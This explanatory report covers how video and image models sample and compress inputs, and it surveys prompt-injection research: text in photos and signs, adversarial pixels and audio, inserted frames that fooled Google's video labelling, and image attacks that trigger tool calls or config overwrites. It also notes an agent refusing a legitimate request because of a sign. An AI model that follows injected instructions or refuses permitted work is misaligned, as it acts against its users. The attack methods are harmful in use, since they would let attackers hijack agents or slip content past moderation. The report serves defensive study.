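# Hidden instructions and harmful content in images and video, and the limits of screening by sampling

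## How multimodal models read images and video, and how their inputs are screened

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or sound as well as text. People use them to describe photographs, summarise recordings, operate software from screenshots and, increasingly, moderate what other people upload. A photograph can contain writing that the model follows as an instruction, and a video can contain violence or pornography that an automated moderator misses. Companies therefore rely on screening, the automated inspection of inputs and outputs for hidden instructions or prohibited content. Inspecting every frame of every video is expensive, so most systems inspect a sample of the frames at reduced resolution. What they miss depends largely on how a model processes video.

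### From file to answer

A video language model is a multimodal model that answers questions about a video or describes it in text. If someone gives it a ten-minute video in full HD (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) at 30 frames per second, software first decodes the file into 18,000 frames. These frames already lack part of the original scene. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, treat any recording as a lossy trace because the camera, resolution, compression and editing each remove something, so two different scenes can produce the same footage.

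The next step is frame sampling, which means choosing a few frames for analysis and ignoring the rest. In the standard pipeline that *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) describes, only the chosen frames go to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pictures into numbers. A common research protocol gives LLaVA-Video-7B, an openly available video language model, 64 evenly spaced frames. For the ten-minute video, that is one frame in 281, or one every nine or ten seconds. Anything that happens only between those frames is lost, because no later stage can recover a frame that the sampler has discarded (Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi, *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?*, 2026). Some designs use a little information from the skipped frames. The codec-guided method, for example, uses the motion records that the file keeps for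 them to decide how to compress the chosen frames, but the skipped pictures still never reach the encoder.

The frames are then scaled down. The encoder in *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026), a model for real-time video, works on images 560 pixels across and divides each into a grid of about 40 by 40 patches, each 14 pixels wide. A full HD frame resized to that square keeps roughly 15 percent of its pixels. A number plate that was 60 pixels wide becomes about 17 pixels wide, little more than one patch.

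The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A connector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The results are tokens, the units a model takes as input and providers use for billing. One frame becomes tens to thousands of tokens. If the model also takes sound, a separate encoder usually turns the soundtrack into tokens.

Most systems compress the visual tokens again, typically by averaging neighbours. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 14-by-14 grid reduced to 7 by 7, which leaves a quarter of the tokens. Averaging does little harm to a blue sky, but it blends a small object in a corner into its surroundings. According to *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-Video-7B ends up with a 13-by-13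 grid per frame in the 64-frame protocol, so the whole ten minutes becomes 10,816 visual tokens. Systems compress this heavily because the context window, the maximum number of tokens a language model can handle at once, also has to hold the instructions, the earlier conversation and the answer. A designer who wants more frames generally has to accept less detail in each.

Finally, the language model processes the visual tokens together with the user's text and writes an answer. Information can be lost at this step too. Cao and colleagues compared the full LLaVA-Video-7B model with its vision encoder on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos in each of three categories (violence, crime and pornography). The two did about equally well on the harmless videos, but the full model did markedly worse than the encoder on the harmful ones, although the inputs were identical. The encoder's output still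 contained evidence that was missing from the model's answers. This result comes from one model and one probing method, but it means that a model can fail to report what a frame shows even when the frame has survived sampling, resizing and compression.

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, write the chain compactly. For a video V and a question q, a sampler π picks a set of frames, S = π(V, q). A visual pathway g, which covers the encoder, the connector and the compression, turns those frames into tokens, and the language model h produces the answer:

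y = h(g(V_S), q)

The full video V does not appear in the last line. Zhu and colleagues call it omission when the sampler skips the harmful frames, and suppression when the sampler includes those frames but their harmful content is lost in processing. Denser sampling helps against omission but may not help against suppression.

### How the sampler chooses

Uniform sampling takes frames at equal intervals. It needs no model and uses almost no compute. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, and Google warns developers that this may miss details in rapid motion or quick scene changes. Other systems cap the number of frames, as *Penguin-VL* (2026) does for long videos, so the sampling interval (the time between two inspected frames) grows as the video gets longer.

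Similarity-based sampling starts with a denser set of candidate frames and drops near-duplicates. It covers varied footage better than sampling at a fixed interval, but it selects frames without using the question asked about the video. It also saves limited computation, because in the usual design an encoder must process every candidate before the sampler can reject it. *Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs* (2026) aims to avoid this extra encoding.

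Prompt-guided sampling scores candidate frames for relevance to the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the question is about the goals in a football match, the sampler will favour frames of the goalmouth. Frames of a fight in the stands score low, so the sampler may drop them, even though they matter most to a moderator.

Steunou and colleagues collected results for several samplers on LLaVA-Video-7B, with a budget of about 64 frames. On LongVideoBench, a test of questions about long videos, uniform sampling gave 58.9 percent correct answers and the best prompt-guided method gave 63.9. On Video-MME, another test, the same method gained only about one point, from 64.4 to 65.5. Prompt-guided sampling helps when the question identifies a few scattered moments. A moderator usually has a long list of things that might be in the video rather than such a question, so the five-point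 gain may not carry over to screening.

### Material that addresses the model

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. For example, a café might have a sign in its window that tells AI assistants to answer in French. A tourist photographs the window and asks an assistant, in English, when the café closes. If the assistant replies in French, it has followed the sign's instruction.

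This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction is in material that the model reads while working, which could also be a web page or a screenshot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes indirect from direct injection by who the attacker is. In indirect injection, a third party plants the instruction and the user is often the victim, whereas in direct injection the user is the attacker. If the café ran a chatbot instructed to answer only in English, and a customer uploaded a picture of the same sign to get around that restriction, the injection would be direct.

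NIST attributes the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. In the café case, the tokens from the tourist's question and the photograph form one sequence, and nothing in it reliably marks the words on the sign as data rather than instructions.

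A text-only filter receives only the harmless question about closing time. The words on the sign reach the system as pixels, which are converted to visual tokens, so there is no transcript to check. NVIDIA's security researchers say that newer models process visual tokens directly in their core layers, without a separate image-to-text step. An operator can run text recognition on every image first, but the filter will then miss any text that the model can read and the recogniser can't.

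Commercial filters have only recently begun to screen images. Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that applications can call to check prompts and responses, added image screening on June 25, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026). The service's direct interface accepts images, but nearly all of its ready-made integrations with other Google Cloud products scan only text. A developer who relies on one of these text-only integrations can filter written prompts but not instructions that appear inside an image, such as words on a sign.

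### Material that addresses people

Unlike a hidden instruction, a clip of a beating in the middle of a cookery video is aimed at human viewers rather than the model. The failure occurs when a moderator judges the video safe or a summary mentions only the cooking. Cao and colleagues worry especially about viewers who skim a video and rely on the summary to warn them.

The screener, the model and the human viewer may each get a different version of the same file. The viewer gets every frame of a video at full size. A screener might get one small frame every few seconds, and the model that later answers questions about the video might get a different selection of frames at another resolution. An encoder can pick up pale lettering that a person misses, and resizing can even bring out text that nobody could read in the original. If the screener finds nothing, that result therefore applies only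 to the version it inspected.

Injection and harmful content need different screening. To catch injected instructions, an operator who controls the pipeline can screen exactly the frames the model receives, at the same size. With prompt-guided sampling, the operator has to screen again for each new question because the selection changes, but this is possible in principle. Screening for harmful content has to cover the whole video, because that is what people watch.

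### The layers of screening

A filter usually checks the request first. NIST describes detection systems that use separately prompted or specially trained models to classify the user's input, the model's output, or both as harmful or undesirable. It recommends them as one of several layers of defense, because attackers can target the filter too, and the filter may fail on the same inputs as the model behind it.

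The simplest layer for pictures and video is a per-frame checker, which classifies each inspected frame separately, as if it were a photograph. It takes little compute and suits content that is recognizable from a single frame, such as nudity. It is also order-blind, meaning that rearranging a video's frames doesn't change the result. The café sign would probably pass, because a photograph of a shop window breaks no rule about images.

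A video language model can serve as the judge instead. It receives several frames together and can, at least in principle, connect them. It can also apply a written policy rather than a fixed list of categories. Besides costing money, though, this judge runs the whole pipeline described above, with its own sampler and compression. A more capable language model therefore does not help with frames that were never sampled.

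Human reviewers come last and see the most, since they can watch the original file and rewind it. There are far too few of them to watch everything, so they mostly review what an automated layer has flagged or a user has reported. If the automated layers miss something, often no person looks at it either. A system in which a quick test decides which items a slower test examines is called a cascade. Its misses add up, because a video that the quick test clears never reaches the slower one.

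### Three rates

Suppose 50 of 1,000 videos contain harmful material. A moderator flags 30 of those 50, along with 19 of the 950 harmless ones.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate | Share of videos containing harmful material in which the model reports none | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless items that are flagged | 19 of 950, or 2% |

The moderator classifies 961 of the 1,000 videos correctly, but this 96 percent accuracy is misleading because the moderator misses two in five harmful videos. Its low false alarm rate is also misleading, since 19 of the 49 videos flagged for review are harmless. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, a more sensitive setting catches more violations but may also raise more false alarms. An omission rate is hard to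 judge without a false alarm rate, since a moderator that flags everything omits nothing. The omission rate covers both suppression and skipped frames, and some studies report its complement, the detection rate.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal is met. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful when the model's output is what the attacker intended. If the goal is an answer in French, and 30 of 200 photographs of the café sign produce one, the rate is 15 percent. If another team counts any answer that mentions the sign and finds 90 among the same 200, its rate is 45 percent, even though the model is no weaker. The number of tries also matters. If each try succeeds 15 percent of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with ten tries gets at least one success about 80 percent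 of the time.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons of attack success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that attack success rates should be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each study measured its own quantity validly.

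Attack success rates from different studies are comparable only if the goals, the number of tries and the method of judging all match. The method of judging alone can change the result. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators from the literature over the same 1,040 text responses from two models and got success rates between 1.9 and 7.7 percent. Labels from a single human annotator put the models at 4.2 and 5.0 percent, which is no real difference. But one evaluator rated the older model as more vulnerable (a gap that did not survive correction for multiple tests), and another rated the newer one as more vulnerable. Only five of the 76 papers the team reviewed had developed their own definition of harm. The experiment involved no images, but the same problem arises with images and video, where one study may count a single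 altered word as success and another only a completed theft of data.

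## Laboratory experiments with instructions hidden in images, scenes and sound

An attacker can give a multimodal model instructions through images or sound in three main ways. The attacker can put readable words in a picture or in a scene that a camera films, change a picture's pixels slightly so that the model answers as if it had received an instruction, or put the instruction in audio. Researchers report success rates from 0 to 100 percent. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the attacker knew, what the user had asked for and what counted as success.

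### Three carriers

Instructions written as readable text in an image work because multimodal models read well. A model that answers questions about invoices or street scenes has to read the words in them, and, as with the café sign, nothing reliably marks those words as data rather than instructions. A person can also read the words if they are large and dark enough. Text in nearly the same shade as the wall behind it is easier for a person to overlook, but the model may miss it too.

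Pixel changes instead exploit the way a model receives a picture, as a long list of numbers that all affect the vision encoder. Someone who can work out how each number influences the answer can shift many of them slightly, and the small effects add up. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a soft prompt, a set of vectors that researchers feed directly into a language model to steer it. Users can't type vectors into a chat window, but the pipeline turns every image into vectors, so whoever controls the image has some control over them. A person looking at the altered picture sees the original subject, perhaps with faint grain.

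Sound allows both approaches. A recording can contain a spoken command, which a listener would hear, or small changes to the waveform, which a listener would probably miss or take for noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They targeted models that process recordings and text together, as voice assistants do. The attacker can alter only the audio and doesn't know what the user will say to the assistant. The team's system, AudioHijack, prepares a recording against many user contexts at once, and the attack also works in contexts outside that set. It draws the model's attention towards the altered sound. Some of these models convert sound into discrete units, which stops an attacker from directly calculating the effect of a small change. The team could still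 estimate the effect, so the conversion offers little protection. Most earlier work on audio concerned jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and far fewer researchers have studied recordings that make an assistant act against its user.

### Words in a photograph

In the simplest experiment with embedded text, Nagaraja and colleagues wrote instructions onto everyday photographs from COCO, a public image collection, and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The attacker could see the model's answers but not its inner workings. The goal was to make the model print a harmless fixed string instead of describing the picture. When the lettering was bright and obvious, the twelve wordings they tried succeeded in 73 to 100 percent of attempts.

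The team then tried to hide the lettering from people. When they gave all the letters a single colour close to the background's, the best version succeeded 64 percent of the time. When they matched the colour letter by letter, the success rate peaked at 25 percent, and when they blended each pixel of the text into the picture, it never passed 10 percent. Very small lettering failed almost completely. Hiding the text from people also hid much of it from this model. This helps defenders, because an attacker who wants a reliable effect has to leave something that a person or a text detector could find.

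These rates come from an unusually easy setting for the attack, because the model received each photograph without a question from a user and so had no other task. The tourist outside the café has asked about closing time, so the attack succeeds only if the model follows the sign's instruction instead of answering the question or while answering it.

### Signs in the physical scene

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed the text on paper bags, books, screens and posters instead of adding it to the image file. The attacker is assumed to know only public facts, such as the system's name, and cannot see the user's request or test attacks on the target. They tested ten models, mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Gemini 1 and Llama 3.2. In a simulated city and simulated interiors,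 the models answered questions about what they saw, planned tasks and navigated.

An attempt counted as a success if the reply contained a target word from the sign. By that measure, attacks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, task and simulator. The clear exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16 to 35 percent, which the team attributes to its weaker reading of text in images. If they are right, the model resisted the attacks because of a limitation that developers are trying to remove.

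The criterion is loose because, in a question-answering task, a reply that merely quoted the sign would count even if the model then answered correctly. The criterion is more convincing in navigation tasks, where the system had to choose from a short list of actions such as stopping or turning left.

The team also drove a small camera-equipped ground vehicle through an office, a building and an outdoor road area, with six of the models choosing its route. The attack succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time. Distance made a large difference, with success rates of 81 to 99 percent at one metre and 5 to 36 percent at five metres. Darkness mattered less, with rates of 55 to 97 percent at night. At 60 degrees from head-on, the signs worked just 3 to 31 percent of the time, so the results only partly support Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as highly robust to the viewing angle. Ten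 volunteers rated the text's readability at that angle three out of five, so people could still read much of the text that the models no longer followed.

A passer-by could read a sign like this and might find it odd, but would have no particular reason to connect it with an approaching vehicle. A distant sign also gets easier to read as the vehicle approaches, so the low rates at five metres are less reassuring than they seem.

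### Commercial models with a competing task

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding of these experiments. The team attacked three leading commercial models of spring 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three openly available ones. It could reach the commercial models only through their public interfaces. Each of the 100 test cases paired a scanned document with an ordinary question about it. The team could change only the image, to which it added one line of text.

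In the first scenario, the operator's hidden instructions contained invented personal details about a user and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the reply contained the detail the attacker wanted. This happened in 90 percent of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and 99 percent with each of the other two commercial models.

In the second scenario, the model had access to a tool, a function that does something outside the conversation, such as making a payment. The attack counted as successful only if the model called the tool the attacker had chosen, with exactly the right details and in the format that would trigger it. Announcing the call or writing code for it didn't count. The attack succeeded in 47 percent of cases against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 85 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 85 to 100 percent against the three open models.

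These figures come from a search in which an automated attacker could revise its text and try again up to 1,600 times for each case. Without the search, prepared text produced the unwanted tool call in 6 percent of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The rates were also lower when the attacker could not practise on the target model. Text the team had developed against Claude Opus 4.7 produced the call in 20 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker could practise on the target model but with a different document and question, the rates were 30 and 56 percent.

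The added line was small but legible. When the team lowered its contrast until it nearly matched the page, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped making the call, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still made it 77 percent of the time. The trade-off Nagaraja and colleagues found on an older model therefore holds for the first two models but barely applies to Gemini.

A further test simulated an agent in a group chat and attacked it with an image combined with a written message. The agent's instructions told it to distrust outside content, and an attack succeeded only if the agent overwrote one of its own configuration files without saying anything else. Written messages alone, after a search of the same length, never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32 percent of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised the rates to 90 and 100 percent. Strong resistance to written injection may therefore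 be poor evidence that a system is secure when it also accepts images.

### Pixel changes without any text

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues showed that invisible changes could do more than force a fixed reply. Earlier attacks of this kind typically made a model produce the same string whatever the user asked, which a user would notice at once. Zhang and colleagues wanted answers that still fitted the question and the picture but had a slant of the attacker's choosing. They set two conditions. For a question p about an image x, with an alteration δ and an aim z, the model's answer y has to satisfy

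α(y, z) = 1 and β(p, x, y) = 1,

where α checks that the answer serves the aim and β checks that it is a proper answer to the question about the original image. A third requirement keeps δ small. In the main experiments, no colour value moved by more than about an eighth of its range.

The team tested twelve aims on three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The aims included a positive or negative tone, a political slant, a reply in Spanish, an advertisement and a link to a malicious site. The attacker had full access to the model and prepared each image using sample questions that were not in the test. MiniGPT-4 answered in Spanish 80 percent of the time, about as often as when the user asked for Spanish in writing. The advertisement appeared in 33 to 51 percent of answers and the link in 22 to 31 percent. But LLaVA's answers were negative only 5 percent of the time with the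 image meant to make them so, compared with 3 percent for an unaltered picture. MiniGPT-4's answers about unaltered pictures were already neutral 66 percent of the time, so a 70 percent success rate for neutrality is little evidence that the altered image had an effect.

LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when a written prompt told it to, but it did so for 21 percent of questions about an altered image. Zhang and colleagues suspect that later training had suppressed this ability and that the image restored it. The models tested also failed to recognise even black words on a white background. The altered images contained no text, so a screener that looks for text in pictures would not have flagged them.

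Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make a model answer a different question from the one the user asked. For example, a user might ask something else about a photograph, and the model would answer as if asked what animal it shows, naming one that isn't there. The attacker knows the user's question and the original photograph but has no access to the target model, so the attacker prepares the image using a different, openly available model. The attack succeeds if the target model carries out the attacker's task.

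Across six open models and three image collections, the attack's average success rate was 66 percent, compared with 41 percent for the best of four earlier methods. It succeeded in 81 to 96 percent of cases against three models (InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA), but in 13 to 29 percent against Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the six. For each target, the team reports results from the practice model that worked best, but a real attacker might not know which one that is.

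The commercial models in *Repeat-After-Me* resisted pixel-based attacks much better. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three methods taken from or modelled on earlier research. Two never succeeded on any of the six models, and the third had a success rate of at most 10 percent on the tool call. They suggest that the attack is difficult because its goal is so precise. An attacker can fool a ten-category classifier by pushing an image into any of the nine wrong categories, but a tool call is a long string of tokens that must all be right, and small differences between the model used to prepare the attack and the target can spoil it. Zhang and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-4o, which was no more positive about their altered pictures (23 percent of answers) than about the originals (28 percent). On this evidence, pixel changes are a serious problem for anyone who runs an open model whose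 inner workings an attacker can study, but so far a much smaller one for closed models.

The changes may be more visible than the word "imperceptible" in this literature suggests. Yang and colleagues let each colour value change by at most about 6 percent of its range and measured the results with image-similarity formulas. On one common formula, where 100 means identical, their pictures scored between 71 and 73. Pictures with a visible line of text scored 98 or 99 because most of their pixels were unchanged. These formulas don't measure whether someone scrolling through photographs would notice anything.

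### What a laboratory rate can establish

A few repeatable successes are enough to establish that a weakness exists. *Repeat-After-Me* shows that system designers can't assume the tested models will treat words in a document as content rather than instructions. The exact success rate is less certain. The 47 percent result comes from 100 cases, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and it applies to one set of documents, one kind of goal and one limit on search effort.

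Low rates are weaker evidence than high ones. Before the new method, the best available attack caused the tool call in 9 percent of cases on GPT-5.5 and in none on Claude Opus 4.7. The later figure of 47 percent came from a better attack on the same models.

None of these experiments can measure how often anyone exploits the weakness. The researchers chose the images and made every attempt themselves, so the results can't tell us how many uploaded pictures carry an instruction, how many attackers have the skill and motive, or how many attempts would get past the other protections around a deployed product. Estimating that would take data from real traffic. If one upload in a million carried an injection and half of those worked, one upload in two million would be a successful attack, which could still be too many if attackers concentrated on a single valuable target.

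### Signs that an agent should obey

Making models ignore all text in images is not a workable defence for an agent that acts in the world, as *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) explains. A self-driving car might come to a sign telling it to turn right. The road ahead may be blocked, in which case a car that ignores the sign will hit the roadblock. The sign may instead direct customers to a car park, or an attacker may have put it up to send the car over a cliff. The words are identical in all three cases and reach the model as the same kind of pixels, so neither ignoring every sign nor obeying every sign is safe.

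Chang and colleagues tested how seven models, acting as agents that edit pictures or handle household objects, responded to signs. They call a sign helpful if following it leads to a plan that respects safety limits, even where that means overriding the user. The helpful signs included copyright notices and warnings that an appliance was out of order. Misleading signs, which contained instructions for a different or harmful action, are those that make an agent abandon the user's intention or break safety limits if it follows them. An instruction succeeded if the agent's new plan was closer to that instruction than to the user's request.

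Most of the models could read the signs, typically detecting more than 80 percent of them in a separate test. Yet plain misleading signs failed to mislead the models in 88.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The results for helpful signs make this less reassuring.

| Model | Misleading signs followed, no defence | Helpful signs followed, no defence | Misleading signs followed, with defence | Helpful signs followed, with defence |
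|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 followed none of the misleading signs, but it also disregarded more than 96 percent of the helpful ones. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL rank as the safest models in the table when only attacks are measured, because both mostly carried out the user's written request and largely ignored any writing in the scene. Chang and colleagues call this modality laziness. It protects only against crude attacks, since more forceful wording raised the average success of misleading signs on GPT-4o from 8 to 29 percent.

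These rates differ greatly from the 70 percent and more that Ling and colleagues measured, partly because the two teams measured different things. Ling and colleagues selected texts for their effectiveness and looked for a single word in the reply, whereas Chang and colleagues began with plain signs and checked whether a whole plan had changed. Both teams tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their other models differed.

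The defence in the table splits the work into three steps. In the first call, the model lists every sign, label and piece of text in the scene without acting on any of them. In the second, it compares the list with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and classifies the text as helpful or misleading. In the third, it draws up the plan, ignoring the text if it was classified as misleading. If the text was classified as helpful, the model sets the user's request aside and acts on the sign alone. The gain is large for six of the seven models, but the defence needs three model calls instead of one, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge could be too slow for driving. The design also depends heavily on the second step, because a misleading sign classified as helpful replaces the user's request entirely.

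They also tried the arrangement on a robot arm. Without the defence, the arm's GPT-4o agent went to pick up a toy despite a handwritten note that the paint was wet, and refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. With the defence, it handled both correctly. These are single demonstrations, but they show both kinds of mistake in one system.

### Defences that alter or read the image

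Re-encoding an image, for instance as a compressed JPEG, discards fine detail, which pixel attacks tend to rely on. When Chang and colleagues had full access to Qwen2.5-VL, their pixel changes succeeded in 85 to 94 percent of cases, and compression cut this to between 3 and 8 percent. Their own three-step defence let 34 to 56 percent through on the same images. This is to be expected, because the defence looks for signs and these images contained none.

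Yang and colleagues compared five defences against their attack on five of the open models. The best was SmoothVLM, which hides random parts of the picture, runs the model on several such versions and combines the answers. It kept the attack success rate below 10 percent on all five models. With compression, the rate was between 6 and 25 percent, and with small rotations or changes of size it was as high as 39 percent. The comparison leaves out two drawbacks of SmoothVLM. It needs several runs per image, and it may hide the part of the picture that an honest user is asking about.

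Readable text survives such treatment better, because it has to stay legible to be of any use to honest users. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried seven simple defences against their tool-call attack:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
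| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding a filtered transcript of the text | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Adding a filtered transcript and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence works well on all three models. Shrinking the image nearly stops the attack on GPT-5.5 but leaves more than half of the successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the written instructions show almost the opposite pattern. An operator who switches models would have to test the defences again. The filtered transcript does surprisingly badly, given that a second model had read the image and removed anything suspicious from the transcript. This is probably because the main model still received the original image and could read the attacker's line there. Chen, Tsai and colleagues did not measure how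 these defences affected ordinary answers. Blurring a scanned form, for example, could easily make its small print unreadable.

The drawback is clearer in experiments that removed or blocked text. Ling and colleagues compared strict masking, which hides all text in the scene, with loose masking, which hides only certain keywords. Strict masking gave the strongest protection but also removed street names and shop signs, which a navigation system needs. Loose masking kept these but let more attacks through, because the attackers' signs contained no obviously malicious words.

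Chang and colleagues measured how many helpful signs were lost to each defence. On GPT-4o, a filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading signs and all the helpful ones. With a standard text recognition tool, the agent followed between 1 and 5 percent of misleading signs, but only 24 to 36 percent of helpful ones. When a multimodal model read the text instead, the agent followed 65 to 78 percent of helpful signs and up to 14 percent of misleading ones. With the three-step defence, it followed at least 81 percent of helpful signs and no more than about 5 percent of misleading ones. Transcribing signs also creates a new vulnerability, and some misleading signs got through because their transcribed text acted as an ordinary written injection on the next model in the chain.

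### Training, and attackers who know the defence

Developers could in principle train models to resist these attacks. The usual method for pixel changes is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on manipulated images until it answers them correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that a large body of research on this method has had little influence on the language models people use. They suspect this is partly because it lowers accuracy. They did not measure the effect themselves, but cite work in which such training markedly lowered a multimodal model's accuracy even on CIFAR, a basic test with tiny photographs. For readable text, Nagaraja and colleagues propose training models to disregard instructions in images, but did not test the idea. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way might also disregard warnings.

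Developers train some models to give less weight to what a tool returns than to what the user writes. Chen, Tsai and colleagues placed their images in the user's part of the conversation, and expect the attack would be weaker if the image arrived as tool output. This is untested, but it would be an easy precaution, since an application would only have to change where it puts the image.

Almost all the defence results above share a weakness, which is that the attacker prepared the images without knowing about the defence. Chen, Tsai and colleagues say so about their seven. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it harder to fool two separate steps than one. This is plausible, but they infer it from the design.

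Zhang and colleagues did test an adapted attack, on MiniGPT-4. With no defence, images meant to produce a positive tone worked 44 percent of the time, against 18 percent for unaltered pictures. Compression reduced this to 23 percent, close to the rate for unaltered pictures, but random noise, which the paper also counts as a successful defence, raised it to 66 percent. The team then tried a version of the attack that concentrates the changes in a patch. Against compression, this succeeded 52 percent of the time, more often than the original attack did with no defence. Only DiffPure, which uses an image generator to redraw the picture, remained effective, limiting the patch attack to 25 percent, though the generator may need retraining for pictures unlike those it learned from. The patch is plainly visible, and Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that is both concealed and effective against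 defences as an open problem.

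## Tests of commercial products

Researchers who test an open model can look up how many frames it samples from a video and how much it shrinks them. Companies rarely publish such details about their products, so outsiders have to infer them from inputs and outputs. In 2017, for example, a small university team worked out which frames one of Google's services used, with little more than a picture of a building and a picture of a car.

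### Google's video service in 2017

*Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) reports a University of Washington test of a service Google had just launched. The service marks the scene changes in a video, labels what the whole video and each scene show, and gives each label a confidence score. The researchers used three of Google's own sample videos. In each test, they inserted one unrelated picture (a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop) into a video every two seconds. In all twelve combinations of video and picture, the service labelled the video as if it contained only the inserted picture. When the car was added to a video about animals, for example, the top label was "Audi". The top labels had confidence scores of 89 to 99 percent.

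A month later, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, worked out how the service chose its frames. They submitted the same files several times and got identical labels and confidence scores, so the choice was evidently not random. Then they made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building, and the service returned labels about buildings. When they replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car, every label was about cars. When they put the car in the second or any later frame of each second instead, the labels were about the building. Videos with other lengths, frame rates and formats gave the same pattern.

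At 25 frames per second, the first frame of each second makes up 4 percent of a video. Anyone who controlled those frames could decide the labels, whatever the rest of the video showed. In the earlier test, only 2 percent was enough. Hosseini and colleagues don't explain this result, which is odd because half of the frames that the service used would still have shown the original video. Perhaps the service gives more weight to a picture that repeats unchanged than to footage that varies. When they inserted the picture less often than every two seconds, some videos got a mixture of labels.

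They argue that a viewer would still see the original video, because people need about 50 milliseconds to take in a picture and a frame at this rate lasts only 40. They took the 50-millisecond figure from published research on vision and did not test the altered videos on viewers. Changing the soundtrack did not change the labels, so a harmless-looking video could also have carried prohibited audio.

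The service did register each inserted frame of the car as a scene change, even at positions where the frame had no effect on the labels, so it reported 60 scenes in the one-minute video of a building. Its scene detection must therefore have used far more frames than its labelling. Sixty scene changes in a minute would have been a good reason to check the file again, but nothing in the results suggests that the labelling used them.

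These findings describe a labelling service as it worked in the spring of 2017. The team pointed out that someone could use the same trick to get illegal material past a video filter, but did not test the moderation systems of YouTube or any other platform. Because the team could observe only inputs and outputs, it could establish which frames affected the labels, but not why Google built the service that way or when it changed.

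### Choosing frames at random

Hosseini and colleagues proposed keeping the rate of one frame per second but picking the frame at random. A picture inserted once a second would then make up about 4 percent of the sample instead of all of it.

The researchers could not make Google's sampler choose frames at random, so they inserted the pictures at random positions instead. On average, the sampler picks up the same number of inserted frames either way. Even with two inserted frames in every second, the service returned mostly the labels of the original video and none for the inserted picture. In a one-minute video, about five of the 60 sampled frames would have shown that picture, too few to affect the result.

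This is good indirect evidence for the situation they tested, in which a few foreign frames mask a long video. Random sampling helps much less when the harmful material is brief, since a random sample can miss a short clip just as a regular one can. Random sampling may also give different results on two runs of the same file, so an uploader whose video fails could submit it again.

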